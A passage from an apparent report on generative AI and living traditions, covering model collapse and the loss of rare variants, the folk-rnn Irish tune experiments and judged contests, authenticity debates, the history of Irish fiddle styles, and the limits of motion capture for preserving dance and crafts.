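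A value of 0.9 for σ is too high for very rare variants. It roughly fits an ornament that would appear 2.3 times, on average, in each new body of generated music, which gives it about a 10 percent chance of not appearing at all. If the ornament would appear only once on average, that chance rises to about 37 percent, and the long-run share falls from 53 to 23 percent with φ still at 0.1.

A living tradition also changes, so u is not really zero. If fiddlers replaced 5 percent of the ornaments between one model and the next, the first figure would fall from 53 to 43 percent, and the models would keep reproducing some of the dropped ones. Le tested this part of the theory with made-up facts about where people live, and the models gave more outdated answers as the facts changed faster. But an old ornament isn't false the way an old address is, so this part of the equation fits a tradition only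 loosely.

For the main experiments, Le trained simple word-prediction models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. After the first model, each one learned from text that its predecessor had generated, with or without some fresh sentences from the book. Rare words were those outside the 1,000 most frequent. These are the results for Darwin after twelve rounds:

| Training text for each new model | Rare words in the fresh text alone | Rare words kept |
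|---|---|---|
| All generated | none | 20% |
| 10% fresh | 15% | 49% |
| 30% fresh | 40% | 75% |
| 50% fresh | 60% | 86% |
| All past text kept | not measured | 100% |

Melville's book gave very similar results. The middle column matters when applying the equation, because φ differs from the share of fresh data. Here, 10 percent of fresh text contained 15 percent of the rare words.

The models could have lost rare words by chance alone, without any bias against them. Le also ran a simulation that drew words at random in the proportions of the previous text, and its prediction of the share of rare words kept was accurate to within three percentage points. A rare surname can die out by chance in a small village in the same way, and a newcomer who has the name can bring it back. So even an unbiased model would narrow a tradition if it learned mostly from generated examples.

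The loss was slower when Le repeated the experiment with a small language model that had already been trained on a large amount of human writing, and started each round from that original version. After ten rounds of purely generated text, the model kept 59 percent of the rare words. Developers who start from a model already trained on a tradition should therefore lose less of it, though this won't help a tradition that was missing from the model's original training.

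All of Le's experiments used text, so they apply to art only by analogy. A text either contains a word or doesn't, but one ornament can change gradually into another, and a model might produce something halfway between the two. The language models in the experiments were also tiny by current standards.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, studied a case closer to art by retraining the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own pictures for ten rounds. The variety of its pictures fell four times as fast as when they trained it on real photographs, and details vanished from the backgrounds. But when they did the same with a model that writes captions, its vocabulary grew and its captions became more varied, while their grammar got worse. Repeated training on generated material can therefore distort a model's output without making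 it more uniform. The experiments started from 1,000 ordinary captioned photographs, so nobody yet knows which of these effects such training would have on paper-cuts or lacquer patterns.

### Will people keep supplying fresh data?

In these experiments, the researchers decided how much fresh data each model got. Outside a laboratory, fresh data has to come from people, and Le argues that people may stop learning things for themselves when they can ask a model.

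Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and finding it yourself takes time and effort worth 0.3, for a net gain of 0.7. Asking a model takes almost no time or effort, so people gain more by asking as long as the model is right more than 70 percent of the time. As more people ask, their writing repeats the model's mistakes, the next model is trained on that writing, and accuracy falls until it reaches 70 percent. People are then no better off than before the model existed, although they were better off for a while.

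The outcome is less bleak if people differ, because those who find learning hardest still gain from asking AI. It is much better if answers are easy to check. When people can check an answer, which takes 0.05 off their result, and research the question themselves if the answer is wrong, their average result in Le's calculation is 0.93 instead of 0.70, and what they write is correct.

This is a mathematical argument with simulations, and no one has tested it on real users. It also applies to some parts of heritage better than others. A person who needs a paragraph about a festival, or a pattern for a tea towel, may well weigh the effort of learning against the ease of asking a model. But most people who learn the fiddle want to play it themselves, and a model that generates a reel in ten seconds doesn't replace that. Makers who lose paid work to generated designs might stop producing new work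 even if they would rather continue.

### How to keep rare variants

The simplest remedy is to keep the old data. In Le's experiment, models that learned from all the earlier text as well as the newest kept every rare word, because the original book stayed in the training data. Developers can do this easily, which is a strong reason to doubt the most alarming predictions about model collapse. But the experiment counted a word as kept if it appeared anywhere in the training text, which shows that later models could learn the word, not how often they would use it. Keeping old data also can't preserve variants that nobody recorded.

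Archives can fill some of those gaps. According to Donegal Fiddle Music's *Jim Doherty (1939–2012)*, a tune called The Woodpecker survived only in the playing of Doherty, a fiddler from the north of Ireland, and has now been transcribed from it. For that tune, the archive can raise φ from zero to nearly one if developers have permission to use the transcription and include it in every new collection.

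Someone also has to choose which generated material is good enough to reuse, and the obvious method, keeping what the model rates most likely, loses more of the rare material. When Le kept the half of the output that the language model rated most likely, only 5 percent of the rare words survived ten rounds, compared with 57 percent for a random half. Favouring rare words helped the simple models keep 56 percent of them, but it also kept many errors, because mistakes are rare too and a program that looks only at frequency can't distinguish a rare ornament from a wrong note.

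A better test is whether someone can still use the material. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two larger language models on their own output for ten rounds. Sentences with similar meanings became more consistently similar in structure for three rounds, then less so. Discarding text at random didn't prevent the decline, but keeping the passages that another model could answer questions about and summarise correctly did. In experiments with people, languages likewise stay expressive when learners have to use them to communicate. Dancers test a fiddler's music in this way whenever they dance to it, and a committee of tradition bearers could do the same for a training collection.

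Developers could also build models that each learn from a particular community, instead of having everyone use one model. Yang and colleagues see the better results of their fine-tuned Shanghai model as support for this approach. It should help keep communities distinct, but it wouldn't protect the variety within a community if the model learned mainly from one famous workshop.

*Parsing Musical Structure to Enable Meaningful Variations* (2025) describes software that makes variants of one existing Irish tune, so the source and its composer, if known, can still be identified. Many Irish musicians had reacted badly to tools that produce new tunes from a whole collection. The variants are designed to go beyond what the tradition would normally allow, so the software is not a way to preserve it, but it shows that a program can create variety without averaging thousands of tunes.

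### Did records do the same to Irish fiddle playing?

Earlier media also standardised traditions, but supporters of AI can fairly point out that many of those traditions are still alive. Irish fiddle playing is a useful comparison because it had many local styles, and people still blame one recording star for their decline.

The fiddler Michael Coleman was born in County Sligo in 1891 and emigrated to the United States in 1914. He made dozens of records over sixteen years, starting in about 1920. His records and those of James Morrison, another Sligo fiddler in New York, reached rural areas where nobody had heard the Sligo style, according to Boston College's *The Sligo Influence*. Kearney's *Beyond location* reports that scholars see the influence of Coleman and his contemporaries as the "death knell" of many regional styles. Yet the inscription on a monument near his birthplace calls him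 the "saviour of Irish traditional music", according to the Irish Traditional Music Archive. Both descriptions may be right, if his records kept people playing and also led them to play more alike.

It is unclear how much of the change came from records. Taylor notes in *The Echoes of Erin Database* that no one has published Irish sales figures for the records, so an accurate estimate of their influence is impossible. In *Inishowen uncovered*, the fiddler and scholar Liz Doherty (2010) lists several other causes, including radio, migration to the cities and the competitions of Comhaltas Ceoltóirí Éireann, a national music organisation founded in 1951.

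Local styles were recorded too. Taylor counts more than a thousand sides of Irish dance music recorded in Britain and Ireland between the mid-1920s and the late 1950s, by musicians from most Irish counties. People could have bought these, but according to Doherty, many ignored their own local players in favour of popular standards. This suggests that better training data alone may not solve the problem. Even if a model can play in thirty regional styles, it will do little for the lesser-known ones if nearly everyone asks for the most famous.

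Records could also enrich a local style. Pádraig O'Keeffe taught the fiddle in Sliabh Luachra, an area on the border of Cork, Kerry and Limerick. He combined what he heard on records with the playing he had grown up with, and probably gave local fiddlers a wider range of expression. Later, radio and records made the area's own music famous. Kearney tells of Dan Herlihy, a musician who first heard the name Sliabh Luachra in London, from a friend with a new LP, and realised he came from there.

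In County Donegal, players reversed some of the decline. From the mid-1980s, a small group of enthusiasts persuaded older fiddlers who played in their kitchens to teach, and published recordings and books. Allen Feldman and Eamonn O'Doherty had already documented older players from Donegal and Tyrone in *The Northern Fiddler* (1979), which came out of a field-recording project. These records helped, and so did having some of the old players still alive.

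People disagree about how much recordings could have done without those players. Kearney quotes the researcher Hazel Fairbairn, who argues that learning from old records can bring back the technical features of a regional style but not the style itself, which came from local dances and gatherings. Paudie O'Connor, a musician from Kerry, thinks that if someone from New York learned to play exactly like the Sliabh Luachra accordionist Johnny O'Leary, listeners would be right to associate the New Yorker with Sliabh Luachra.

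The revival also standardised the music somewhat. People used "Donegal style" to mean mostly the music of the south-west of the county. Doherty, who comes from Inishowen at the county's northern end, describes fiddle traditions there that the label obscured. Anyone who built a "Donegal" model from the best-known recordings would repeat this mistake.

Generative AI could be better or worse than records at keeping traditions distinct. A record plays the same performance to everyone, whereas a model can give each user something different. But a record preserves an exact performance by a named player, so someone who is tired of Coleman's style can find out whose it is and look for another. A generated reel may blend the playing of forty fiddlers without naming any of them, so a listener who likes one of its ornaments cannot trace it to the person or parish it came from.

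### Has anyone measured this in a living tradition?

No published study seems to have measured whether generative AI has reduced the variety of a living tradition. Even for other kinds of work, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) calls large-scale evidence "relatively limited". It found that where leaderboards rewarded people for standing out, the solutions they submitted became more alike in how they were written, but the underlying ideas did not narrow to a comparable degree. The paper also cites research on a large digital art platform, where image generators made the work less varied in some respects and more varied in others.

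Results like these mean a single score for variety could be misleading. For example, embroiderers might keep all their old motifs but start arranging them in the same way, or they might use new motifs but keep their arrangements as varied as before.

Traditional work can also become more plentiful without becoming more varied. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), which discusses the language and culture of the Hakka people of southern China and Taiwan, accepts that AI could produce more material in a minority language without much loss of variety. It also predicts that a model that favours the dominant form of a language will remove dialect words and other local markers when it rewrites text, even if the meaning stays correct. Nobody has yet tested that prediction on Hakka.

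To measure this effect in a tradition such as fiddle music, researchers could choose twenty common tunes and collect 100 recordings of each from before 2022 and 100 from several years later. Experienced players would count the different ornaments, bowings and versions of the melody in each sample. The samples would have to be the same size, because a larger one would contain more rare variants by chance. The researchers would also have to ask the musicians whether they use generative tools and compare those who do with similar musicians who don't, since online lessons and videos could also be making everyone sound alike.

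Such a study needs a good record of how people play now. Nobody made such a record of Ireland's local fiddle styles before Coleman's recordings arrived, so nobody can say exactly what was lost.

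## Can a machine-made work belong to a tradition?

Michael Coleman's records changed how people played Irish fiddle music, but people had composed all the tunes on them. Software can now compose tunes too. If a fiddler learns a generated reel and dancers enjoy it, some musicians will call it an Irish tune and others won't. Both groups hear the same notes but disagree about whether the tune is authentic. Philosophers and heritage bodies that have tried to define authenticity also disagree about it.

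### Five accounts of authenticity

The German critic Walter Benjamin tied authenticity to an object's history. In *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, Benjamin (1936) argued that even a perfect copy of a painting lacks "its unique existence at the place where it happens to be". The copy hasn't aged, cracked and changed owners as the original has. Benjamin saw gain as well as loss in reproduction, since he thought photographs and films could free art from ritual and bring it to far more people. On his account, a newly generated mural has no history, however old it looks. A dance tune such as a reel is a harder case because it has no original object. The closest equivalent is the chain of players who learned it from one another. Like any new tune, a generated reel starts without such a chain.

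In *Artistic Crimes*, the philosopher Denis Dutton argued that people value art partly as an achievement, and that a forgery misrepresents who achieved what. This gives critics a reason to stop admiring a painting when an expert exposes it as a fake, even though it looks the same. Dutton later distinguished two kinds of authenticity. A work has nominal authenticity if people describe its origin and maker correctly, and expressive authenticity if it truly expresses the values and beliefs of a person or a society. A generated reel has nominal authenticity if its label is honest, but not if someone presents it as an old tune. Whether it has expressive authenticity is less clear. The model has no life in Ireland to express, but its patterns come from thousands of tunes that people made, and a fiddler can put a good deal of herself into playing the reel.

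Conservation specialists who met in Nara, Japan, in 1994 rejected a single test of authenticity for every culture. European conservators had put most weight on original materials, which suits stone buildings better than Japan's wooden temples, where carpenters have replaced decayed parts for centuries. The Nara Document on Authenticity calls for judging a place within its own cultural context, on evidence that can include its use, setting and building techniques as well as its materials. By the same reasoning, whether a generated work can belong to a tradition may depend on the tradition. In Irish music, anyone can generally play a tune they have picked up. Among some peoples of the Pacific coast of North America, a song or crest belongs to a family, and a stranger's version would be wrong however well made.

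UNESCO published twelve ethical principles for living heritage in 2015. The eighth is that authenticity should not become an obstacle to safeguarding, because living heritage keeps changing. The sixth is that each community should assess the value of its own heritage without outside judgement. An outsider therefore can't dismiss an AI-generated reel just because it departs from older ones. The two principles conflict if the tradition's own musicians reject the reel as inauthentic. The sixth should probably take priority, since the eighth is mainly meant to protect communities from other people's ideas of purity.

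The oldest official definition, and the easiest to test, comes from the International Folk Music Council, which met in São Paulo in 1954 and defined folk music as the product of a tradition that has evolved through oral transmission. Three things shape that tradition: continuity with the past, variation by individuals or the group, and selection by the community, which determines the forms that survive. A tune by a known composer can qualify once a community has absorbed it into its unwritten tradition, but a popular song that people adopt unchanged can't, because a community gives music its folk character by remaking it.

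Under the 1954 definition, no reel is traditional when it first appears, whether a person or a program composed it. The drafters had only human composers in mind, but their three conditions concern what happens to a tune after it is composed.

### How folk-rnn learned from tunes

Researchers have tested generated work on practitioners more in Irish music than in most other traditions. This began with folk-rnn, a project that Bob Sturm, a researcher in London, and João Felipe Santos, a doctoral student in Montreal, started as a joke one weekend in 2015. They took data from The Session, a website where players share tunes, and fed it to a program that others had used to imitate Shakespeare.

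That was possible because players of Irish music, who traditionally learned by ear, can also type tunes as plain text in ABC notation, where letters stand for notes and numbers for their length. In *GANs & Reels*, Kolokolova, Billard and colleagues (2020) give the example of the reel "The Merry Blacksmith", which opens with "d2dA BAFA". The small d is an octave above a capital D, and the 2 doubles the length of the first note. A few lines above the melody give the title, key and metre.

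The first model treated this as a string of characters. It took up to 50 characters and estimated the probability of each of the 135 characters that could follow. After "T:", which introduces a title, the next character is nearly always a space. After seven eighth notes in a bar of a reel, one more eighth note and then a bar line will probably follow.

In *Music transcription modelling and composition using deep learning*, Sturm, Santos and colleagues (2016) used this model to generate 72,376 transcriptions. They turned 35,809 of them into audio with synthetic fiddles, banjos and drums, stopping only because they ran out of space. A website called The Endless Traditional Music Session then played them in random sets of seven.

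The researchers marked one tune, "The Mal's Copporim", as a composition teacher would mark a student's work. Its bars were the right length, its two parts had eight bars each, and it was firmly in D major. But the second part lacked direction and ended with very large leaps that nothing earlier had prepared. The researchers also searched the training tunes for its most distinctive bars. They found one of them in a single tune, in another key, and didn't find the final bar in any, so the model had not simply copied an existing tune.

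A second version used whole musical symbols instead of characters. The researchers took 23,636 tunes, removed the titles and ornaments, moved every tune to the same home note, and trained the model on the result. Ornaments are a large part of what distinguishes one local style from another, so this model could learn the outlines of tunes but not how musicians in Sligo or Donegal play them.

Its output was also more regular than its training data. About 68 percent of the generated tunes had the most common layout, two repeated parts of eight bars each, compared with 54 percent of the real ones. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because people who type in tunes sometimes forget the repeat signs. But such a gap is also likely with a model that favours common patterns.

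### How musicians responded

When the researchers announced the website on The Session's forum, most of the replies were critical. A member called hnorbeck found the results "rather dull". Another thought a good musician would have to play a few of them before they could make sense, if they ever could. A third wrote, "Teach it to dance first?!" A harper enjoyed playing the opening of "The Mal's Copporim" and thought its first two phrases would be a fun start for a person to finish. Interalia Magazine's *‘Machine folk’ music composed by AI shows technology’s creative side* describes opinion as divided, with some members intrigued.

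These comments were mostly about quality, which later models improved. A better model would do less to address the objections to a volume of 3,000 tunes from the second version. In *Folk the Algorithms*, Sturm and Ben-Tal (2021) quote a member called Ergo, who feared that people would one day mistake some of the tunes for traditional ones and thought it "reckless to send 3,000 machine-created fiddle tunes into the world". Members of a Swedish folk music group on Facebook objected that the researchers had taken from musicians without giving anything back, and that the software would leave composers with less work.

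The Irish harper Úna Monaghan, who worked with the researchers, argued that players learn this music by ear and connect it with dances, places and other players, so a model of transcriptions does not model the music itself. A generated tune also mixes regions and periods. A musician who gets one on paper has to choose between correcting it to fit the tradition and playing it as written, against her own training.

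The researchers then tested how hard it would be to make a convincing album. Daren Banarsë, a composer who plays in Irish sessions, went through several hundred generated tunes and chose 20. Sturm (2018) reports in *Let's Have Another Gan Ainm* that these made up most of the album's 31 tunes. Banarsë altered most of them slightly and a few a great deal, and in one case he joined material from two generated tunes. Experts reviewed the album without knowing where the tunes came from, and liked it. Sturm and Ben-Tal give much of the credit to the performers and to Banarsë's selection, which seems right. The album shows that a skilled musician can find usable tunes in the output, but it is little evidence of how good the average generated tune is.

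The professional musicians who played on the project did not want to be too closely associated with it. They had agreed to play the tunes and had been paid, so they were presumably worried about their reputations, because they expected other musicians to care where the tunes came from.

### The AI Music Generation Challenge

Sturm next set up a contest judged by traditional musicians. The first round was the Joint Conference on AI Music Creativity's *AI Music Generation Challenge 2020* (2020), in which entrants competed to produce the most plausible double jigs, compared with the 365 in Francis O'Neill's 1907 collection. The 2021 round moved to the slängpolska, a Swedish dance, and five professional musicians judged six systems. According to Sturm's *The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2021 Stages 2 & 3 results* (2022), Luca Casini won that round, and the judges' favourites included six of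 the nine tunes drawn at random from his system's output.

The 2022 round returned to Irish music, this time for reels. According to Sturm (2023), in *The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2022*, each of five systems, including the second version of folk-rnn as a benchmark, had to supply 1,000 tunes. The entrant chose one for the judges, and the organisers drew nine more at random. This is a much stricter test than an album, because the random draw would have exposed a system that produced one good reel and 999 bad ones.

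The four judges were Jennikel Andersson, Kevin Glackin, Henrik Norbeck and Paudie O'Connor, two of them Swedish and two Irish. They worked alone at first and rejected any tune that copied an existing one, lacked the rhythm of a reel or used uncharacteristic notes. They scored each remaining tune from 1 to 5 for structure, including whether people could dance to it, and for melody, including its connection to older Irish airs. Then they met for an hour to award prizes.

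The winning reel impressed all four judges, and it was so good that one had suspected plagiarism. Another called it an excellent simple reel that fits well with the tradition, but had left it off their list of favourites because other melodies seemed deeper. Two more reels shared second prize, one of which came from folk-rnn's model with a different method of choosing the notes. One judge thought a highly respected composer might have written that reel, while another said it was "not a tune I would bother playing".

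The judges agreed that the entries were far better than in 2020. "Last time we had either plagiarism or weird stuff", one of them said. But another found none of the 50 tunes "absolutely mind blowing". Two of the tunes were existing reels, "The Dairy Maid" and "Green Garters", that systems had reproduced.

The judges knew that software had produced every entry, and the organisers included no new reels by people. So the results can't show whether the judges would have liked the same tunes more under a fiddler's name, or how many of 50 new human reels they would have wanted to play. Likeness to a book from 1907 is also an odd standard for a living tradition, and the judges often used a better one. One asked whether he or she would play a tune in front of other musicians at the Willie Clancy summer festival in County Clare, and rejected a reel because its second part failed that test. Another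 said that any player would adjust these tunes a bit, as they would O'Neill's.

A side contest on titles went much worse for the software. For eleven of the reels, the judges chose among one title by a person and two by language models. The human titles received 22 votes and the models' titles received one. One model produced "The Changelings", with no sign that the word recalls an old belief that fairies took healthy children and left disabled ones in their place. The human title for the winning reel was no better. Sturm, who is not Irish, had called it "A winter in" a certain Irish town, and the Irish judges said the name would be an insult. Getting the title right took knowledge of what the place means to people in Ireland, which a human composer can also lack.

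### An older comparison with real tunes

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) compared generated tunes with human ones in *TunesFormer*. They trained four models on 214,122 tunes in ABC notation and asked 13 Irish musicians to choose between pairs of melodies. Each pair contained a real tune from The Session and a model's continuation of a tune's first two bars. The musicians skipped tunes they already knew. Choosing the model's version counted as 1, choosing the human one as 0 and having no preference as 0.5, so an average of 0.5 would mean the two did equally well.

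| Model | Engaging | Authentically Irish | Harmonious | Playable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, the type used in folk-rnn | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| RWKV | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TunesFormer | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Every average is below 0.5, so the musicians preferred the human tunes overall, but the margins are tiny. All sixteen averages are multiples of one twenty-sixth, which suggests that each musician judged only one pair per model. An authenticity score of 0.46 would then be 6 points out of 13, where an even result would be 6.5. That difference is too small to show whether musicians find TunesFormer's melodies less Irish than real ones. The older type of model did clearly worse on engagement, with 2.5 points out of 13.

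These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and a human tune supplied the first two bars in each case. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to argue that players will always hear the difference and that generated tunes can therefore never belong to a tradition.

### Provenance and sound

Listeners' judgements of how a tune sounds also depend on what they believe about its origin. In May 2017 the *Daily Mail* published an article about folk-rnn with a 30-second recording from one of the project's workshops. Readers called the music bland, robotic and "totally lifeless". Sturm and Ben-Tal point out that the musicians were playing a real traditional tune. Newspaper readers are not session players, and nobody ran a controlled comparison, but it is hard to explain "robotic" except by the headline.

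Dutton's account of forgery offers a defence of people who think less of a tune after learning that a machine made it, even if they can't hear a difference. When people admire a tune, they partly admire somebody for making it, so they are entitled to change their minds on learning that nobody did. The opposing view is that this is prejudice and that people should judge only the notes.

Dutton's argument still applies to Irish music, even though many of its best-known tunes have no known composer, because somebody did compose them. "Gan ainm", which gave the album its title, means "no name", and every generated tune on it carried that label. A player who hears "gan ainm" will assume that somebody made the tune and that others liked it enough to pass it on. Neither was true of the generated tunes before Banarsë chose them. The label was accurate, but it hid the tunes' machine origin, which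 mattered most to the people objecting on the forum.

*Parsing Musical Structure to Enable Meaningful Variations* describes the software that varies one Irish tune at a time, which is an attempt to meet this objection. The software uses rules and has no trained model. It first finds the repeated patterns in a melody and replaces each with a symbol. If a melody went D E F D E F G, the program could write it as X X G, where X stands for D E F. It then makes a random change to this shorter description, such as replacing the F in X with an A, and expands it again to get D E A D E A G. Both copies of the pattern change together, so the melody keeps its repetitions, whereas making random changes directly to the notes would soon turn it into noise.

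The researchers applied up to 100 such changes to tunes from a collection of 1,195. After five changes, "A Trip to Galway" was still easy to recognise. After 10 to 30, it was a new tune with an audible connection to the old one. After 100, the two sometimes shared only the mode, the set of notes around a tune's home note. At that point, a listener could not name the source without knowing the software's history.

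Being honest about where a tune came from is probably not enough to make it acceptable. If it were, the hundredth version should be as acceptable as the fifth, which seems unlikely. Musicians who want to know a tune's origin probably also want to hear that origin in the music, as players can recognise a reel in a good setting of it. The researchers did not ask musicians whether they would accept the variants, so this is a guess. The variants also ignore rhythm and can end in the wrong place, which would put players off regardless of where the variants came from.

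Some institutions have already decided that how music is made matters more than how it sounds. The same paper reports that The Session has banned AI-generated tunes. In January 2026 the music shop Bandcamp banned music made wholly or largely by AI, and Sweden's official charts removed a song that was already a hit after ruling it mainly AI-generated, according to TechRepublic's *Bandcamp and Sweden Hit Back Against AI-Generated Music* (2026).

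In Irish music, then, whether people accept a tune into the tradition seems to depend more on its provenance than on its sound, though sound affects whether anyone wants to play it. This fits Nara's approach, since the musicians are applying their own criteria. The same finding would be a poor guide to a craft whose buyers have never asked who drew the pattern.

### Does playing a tune make it traditional?

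A more generous view is that musicians decide what belongs to a tradition by what they play. Irish musicians have adopted polkas from central Europe and tunes by living composers, and after a generation few people mind. If a generated reel spreads from pub to pub and players change it, it meets all three conditions of the 1954 definition, and it would be strange to exclude it because a machine wrote it.

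There is some evidence that this process can start. Sturm and Ben-Tal report that some of the musicians they worked with have added generated tunes to their regular repertoire. Most of the musicians also varied the tunes in performance, especially at the ends of phrases. Norbeck said that one tune from the second version of folk-rnn could have been by Paddy Fahy or Sean Ryan, two admired composers of Irish tunes. If he is the hnorbeck who found the first batch dull, a better model changed his opinion of the music.

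There is less evidence of selection by a wider community. The researchers built a website, The Machine Folk Session, where people could share generated tunes that they had edited and played. Several hundred people a month used the companion site to generate tunes, but the community the researchers hoped for around the archive had not formed when Sturm and Ben-Tal wrote. People were much keener to make tunes than to learn other people's. By the 1954 definition, a few of these reels may be becoming part of the tradition, but nobody has shown that any already are.

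The objection to the generous view is that selection takes time, and software produces tunes faster than musicians can try them. The four judges in 2022 spent a combined 23 hours on 50 reels before they met. At that rate, the 72,376 transcriptions of 2016 would take one expert about 33,000 hours, or some 18 years of full-time work. Sturm (2020), in *Tunes from the Ai Frontiers*, mentions hundreds of thousands of generated tunes, of which people had explored "only the tiniest sliver", and planned to learn and present one a week for five years, or about 260 in total. Commercial output is far larger. Walshe (2026), in *AI music has become ‘the Ozempic of the industry’*, reports that every two weeks Suno produces as much music as Spotify's whole catalogue.

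Suppose musicians add 1,000 new tunes a year to a shared website and try 500 of them. If one in ten is worth keeping, they will find about 50 good tunes. Now suppose someone adds 9,000 unlabeled generated tunes, of which one in fifty is worth keeping. If musicians still try 500 tunes, chosen at random, about 50 will be human-made and 450 generated, and about 5 of the human tunes and 9 of the generated ones will be good. The musicians will find about 14 good tunes instead of 50, even though the collection holds more good music than before.

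Better models would solve only half of this problem. If the generated tunes were as good as the human ones, musicians would again find 50 good tunes, but 45 of them would be generated. The chance of anyone trying a reel written by a person would fall from one in two to one in twenty. Some composers would probably stop writing tunes, which models need as new training data.

The main weakness of this argument is that real players don't choose tunes at random. Most learn them from friends, teachers and recordings they admire, and a tune that nobody plays can sit on a website for years without doing harm. Sturm and Ben-Tal think the tradition is too strong for any music AI to damage, because it is much more than tunes in a database. They are probably right about a session in Clare, where the regulars would hear a generated reel only if one of them liked it enough to learn it. A learner in a city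 with no sessions, who gets all her tunes from a website, has less protection from generated ones.

Software could perhaps do the first sorting. Sturm and Ben-Tal hoped for an "artificial critic", and the 2022 challenge included a contest for programs that imitate the judges. None of the programs could yet identify the melodies worth practising. The specially built entry came within about half a point, on average, of the nearest human score. On structure it clearly beat a crude program that gave every tune either a 1 or a 3. On melody the crude program was very slightly closer, at 0.43 points against 0.45, though the two averages cover somewhat different sets of tunes. Each program also missed one of the two plagiarised reels.

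Honest labels would help more. If every generated tune were labelled, musicians could skip them all, try a few, or look only at those another player had recommended, and the 1,000 human tunes would be as easy to find as before. Labels would also address Ergo's fear that people will mistake these tunes for old ones, a mistake that matters to scholars and to anyone who trains a later model on the collection. But labels depend on people telling the truth, and a tune in ABC notation is only a few lines of text, with nothing to show how it was made.

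So a musician can believe that a generated reel might one day become traditional and still support The Session's ban. The ban keeps unlimited numbers of untried tunes out of a shared collection, but anyone can still learn one and play it in a pub. The ban would become awkward only if such a reel caught on. Players who had learned it by ear, perhaps without knowing its origin, would want to post their own settings, and the rule, read strictly, would exclude a tune that the community had selected.

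## Can a model keep a performance tradition alive?

A program can write a reel in a few lines of text, but a musician has to play it, keep time for the dancers and notice when they tire. In dance, theatre and storytelling, skills like these make up most of the tradition.

### What a performer learns

The performance scholar Diana Taylor distinguished two ways in which people store knowledge in *The Archive and the Repertoire* (2003). The archive consists of things that last without the people who made them, such as texts, maps and films. The repertoire is what people know by doing, including gestures, songs, dances and rituals, which they pass on in person. A video of a dance belongs to the archive, however good it is. Taylor didn't think one should replace the other, since most societies use both. She criticised colonisers and later scholars in the Americas for treating writing as real knowledge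 and discounting what people remembered through performance.

Much of the repertoire is embodied knowledge, skill held in trained bodies and senses, which a description captures only in part. Rakugo, a Japanese form of comic storytelling more than 300 years old, shows how much a repertoire also depends on the way performers are trained and ranked. One performer sits on a cushion with a fan and a hand towel and plays every character. As Kato, Yasuda and colleagues (2019) explain in *Modeling of Rakugo Speech and Its Limitations*, disciples learn the traditional stories by ear from a master. In Tokyo a beginner, called a zenza, also works as a stage assistant and does housework for the master. It takes three to five years to reach the second rank and about ten more to reach the top rank, and only top-ranked performers may take disciples. Performers cut a story to fit the time available and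 add jokes to suit the occasion.

Some traditions also restrict who may perform. Students of khon, the masked dance of the Thai court, take part in a ceremony that honours their teachers, and masters teach the most sacred dances only to pupils they choose. Someone who watched every step of one of those dances on film would still need permission to perform it.

A generative model learns only from the archive, so what it can pick up depends on what the recordings contain.

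### What motion capture records

The most detailed recordings of dance usually come from motion capture. Technicians place cameras around a room and calibrate them by moving an object of known size through the space, which lets the software calculate each camera's position and direction. They then attach small reflective balls to landmarks on the dancer's body, such as the bony points of the hip and elbow.

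Each camera records a marker as a bright dot, which gives the marker's direction but not its distance. Two cameras give two lines, and the marker is where they cross. More cameras reduce the error and help when an arm hides a marker from one side. The software repeats this many times a second, matches each dot to its marker, and fills short gaps by estimating the missing path.

Motion capture markers sit on the skin, so the software has to estimate where each joint is inside the body. A marker stuck two centimetres too high can shift the estimate. For *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (2026), researchers trained for a day with motion capture practitioners at New York University and learned the methods the practitioners used, which may differ from those in the manuals. Two laboratories could therefore record slightly different skeletons from the same dancer.

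The result is a table of joint positions and rotations over time, which animators apply to a virtual body. For the theatre project in *Audience Amplified* (2025), dancers wore 36 markers, and the researchers standardised every dancer's height to 164 centimetres. Changing a body's proportions can break contact between dancers. If a dancer's 55-centimetre arm just reaches a partner's shoulder, the same joint angles on a 51-centimetre arm will leave a gap of four centimetres. The researchers also found that the dancers looked rigid on a virtual body with 34 bones. The same recorded motion looked more expressive on one with 102, so some of the stiffness came from the virtual body rather than the recording.

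Joint positions show where a body is and, when compared between frames, how fast it moves, but not how hard its muscles are working. Suppose the muscles on one side of a dancer's elbow pull with a turning force of 10 newton-metres and those on the other side with 4. The difference of 6 holds the forearm up. Turning forces of 30 and 24 leave the same difference, so the arm stays in the same place, but the dancer is far more tense. A teacher with a hand on the dancer's arm would feel the tension at once.

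Motion-capture markers can show that two hands meet, but not whether one is resting or pushing. Breathing moves the chest a little, but a simple virtual skeleton has no bones to show it. The recording doesn't show whether a dancer slowed down to express grief or because she was tired.

Researchers can recover some of this. Laban Movement Analysis, a system for describing movement, uses the term Effort for a movement's dynamics, energy and intent. *Emotion Recognition in Contemporary Dance Performances Using Laban Movement Analysis* (2025) adds measures of how movement changes over short periods, which help distinguish a sudden gesture from a sustained one. Electrodes can measure muscle activity, and pressure plates can measure how a dancer shifts her weight. With enough sensors, researchers might be able to directly measure everything on the list except intention, which the dancer can explain.

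### Modelling tools and materials

According to *CalliSense* (2025), a project on teaching Chinese calligraphy, craft workers need to control a tool as well as their bodies, but heritage researchers have paid less attention to tools than to posture. A calligrapher can move their arm along the right path and still press the brush too hard.

The Foundation for Research and Technology–Hellas (FORTH), a Greek research centre, has tried to model more of what makers know. Its Mingei project, which began in 2018, studied glassblowing in France, silk weaving in Germany and the growing of mastic, a tree resin, on the island of Chios. The researchers combined recordings with makers' own explanations and charted the actions and decisions in each craft. These charts can include choices that motion capture misses, such as returning the glass to the furnace because it has become too stiff.

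A later FORTH project, Craeft, adds simulations of the material. The software divides a piece of glass or clay into many small parts and calculates how each one moves when a tool pushes it. This matters because the same hand movement has different results on hot and cool glass. Xenophon Zabulis of FORTH gave a talk on this kind of modelling, "Beyond Movement Capture", at the Hellenic Ministry of Culture's Athens conference.

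A simulation could let an apprentice see what happens if she pulls the glass too early, without wasting any. If the last glassblower in a workshop died, it would also leave a much better record than film. The apprentice would still have to learn how glass at the right temperature feels at the end of a heavy pipe.

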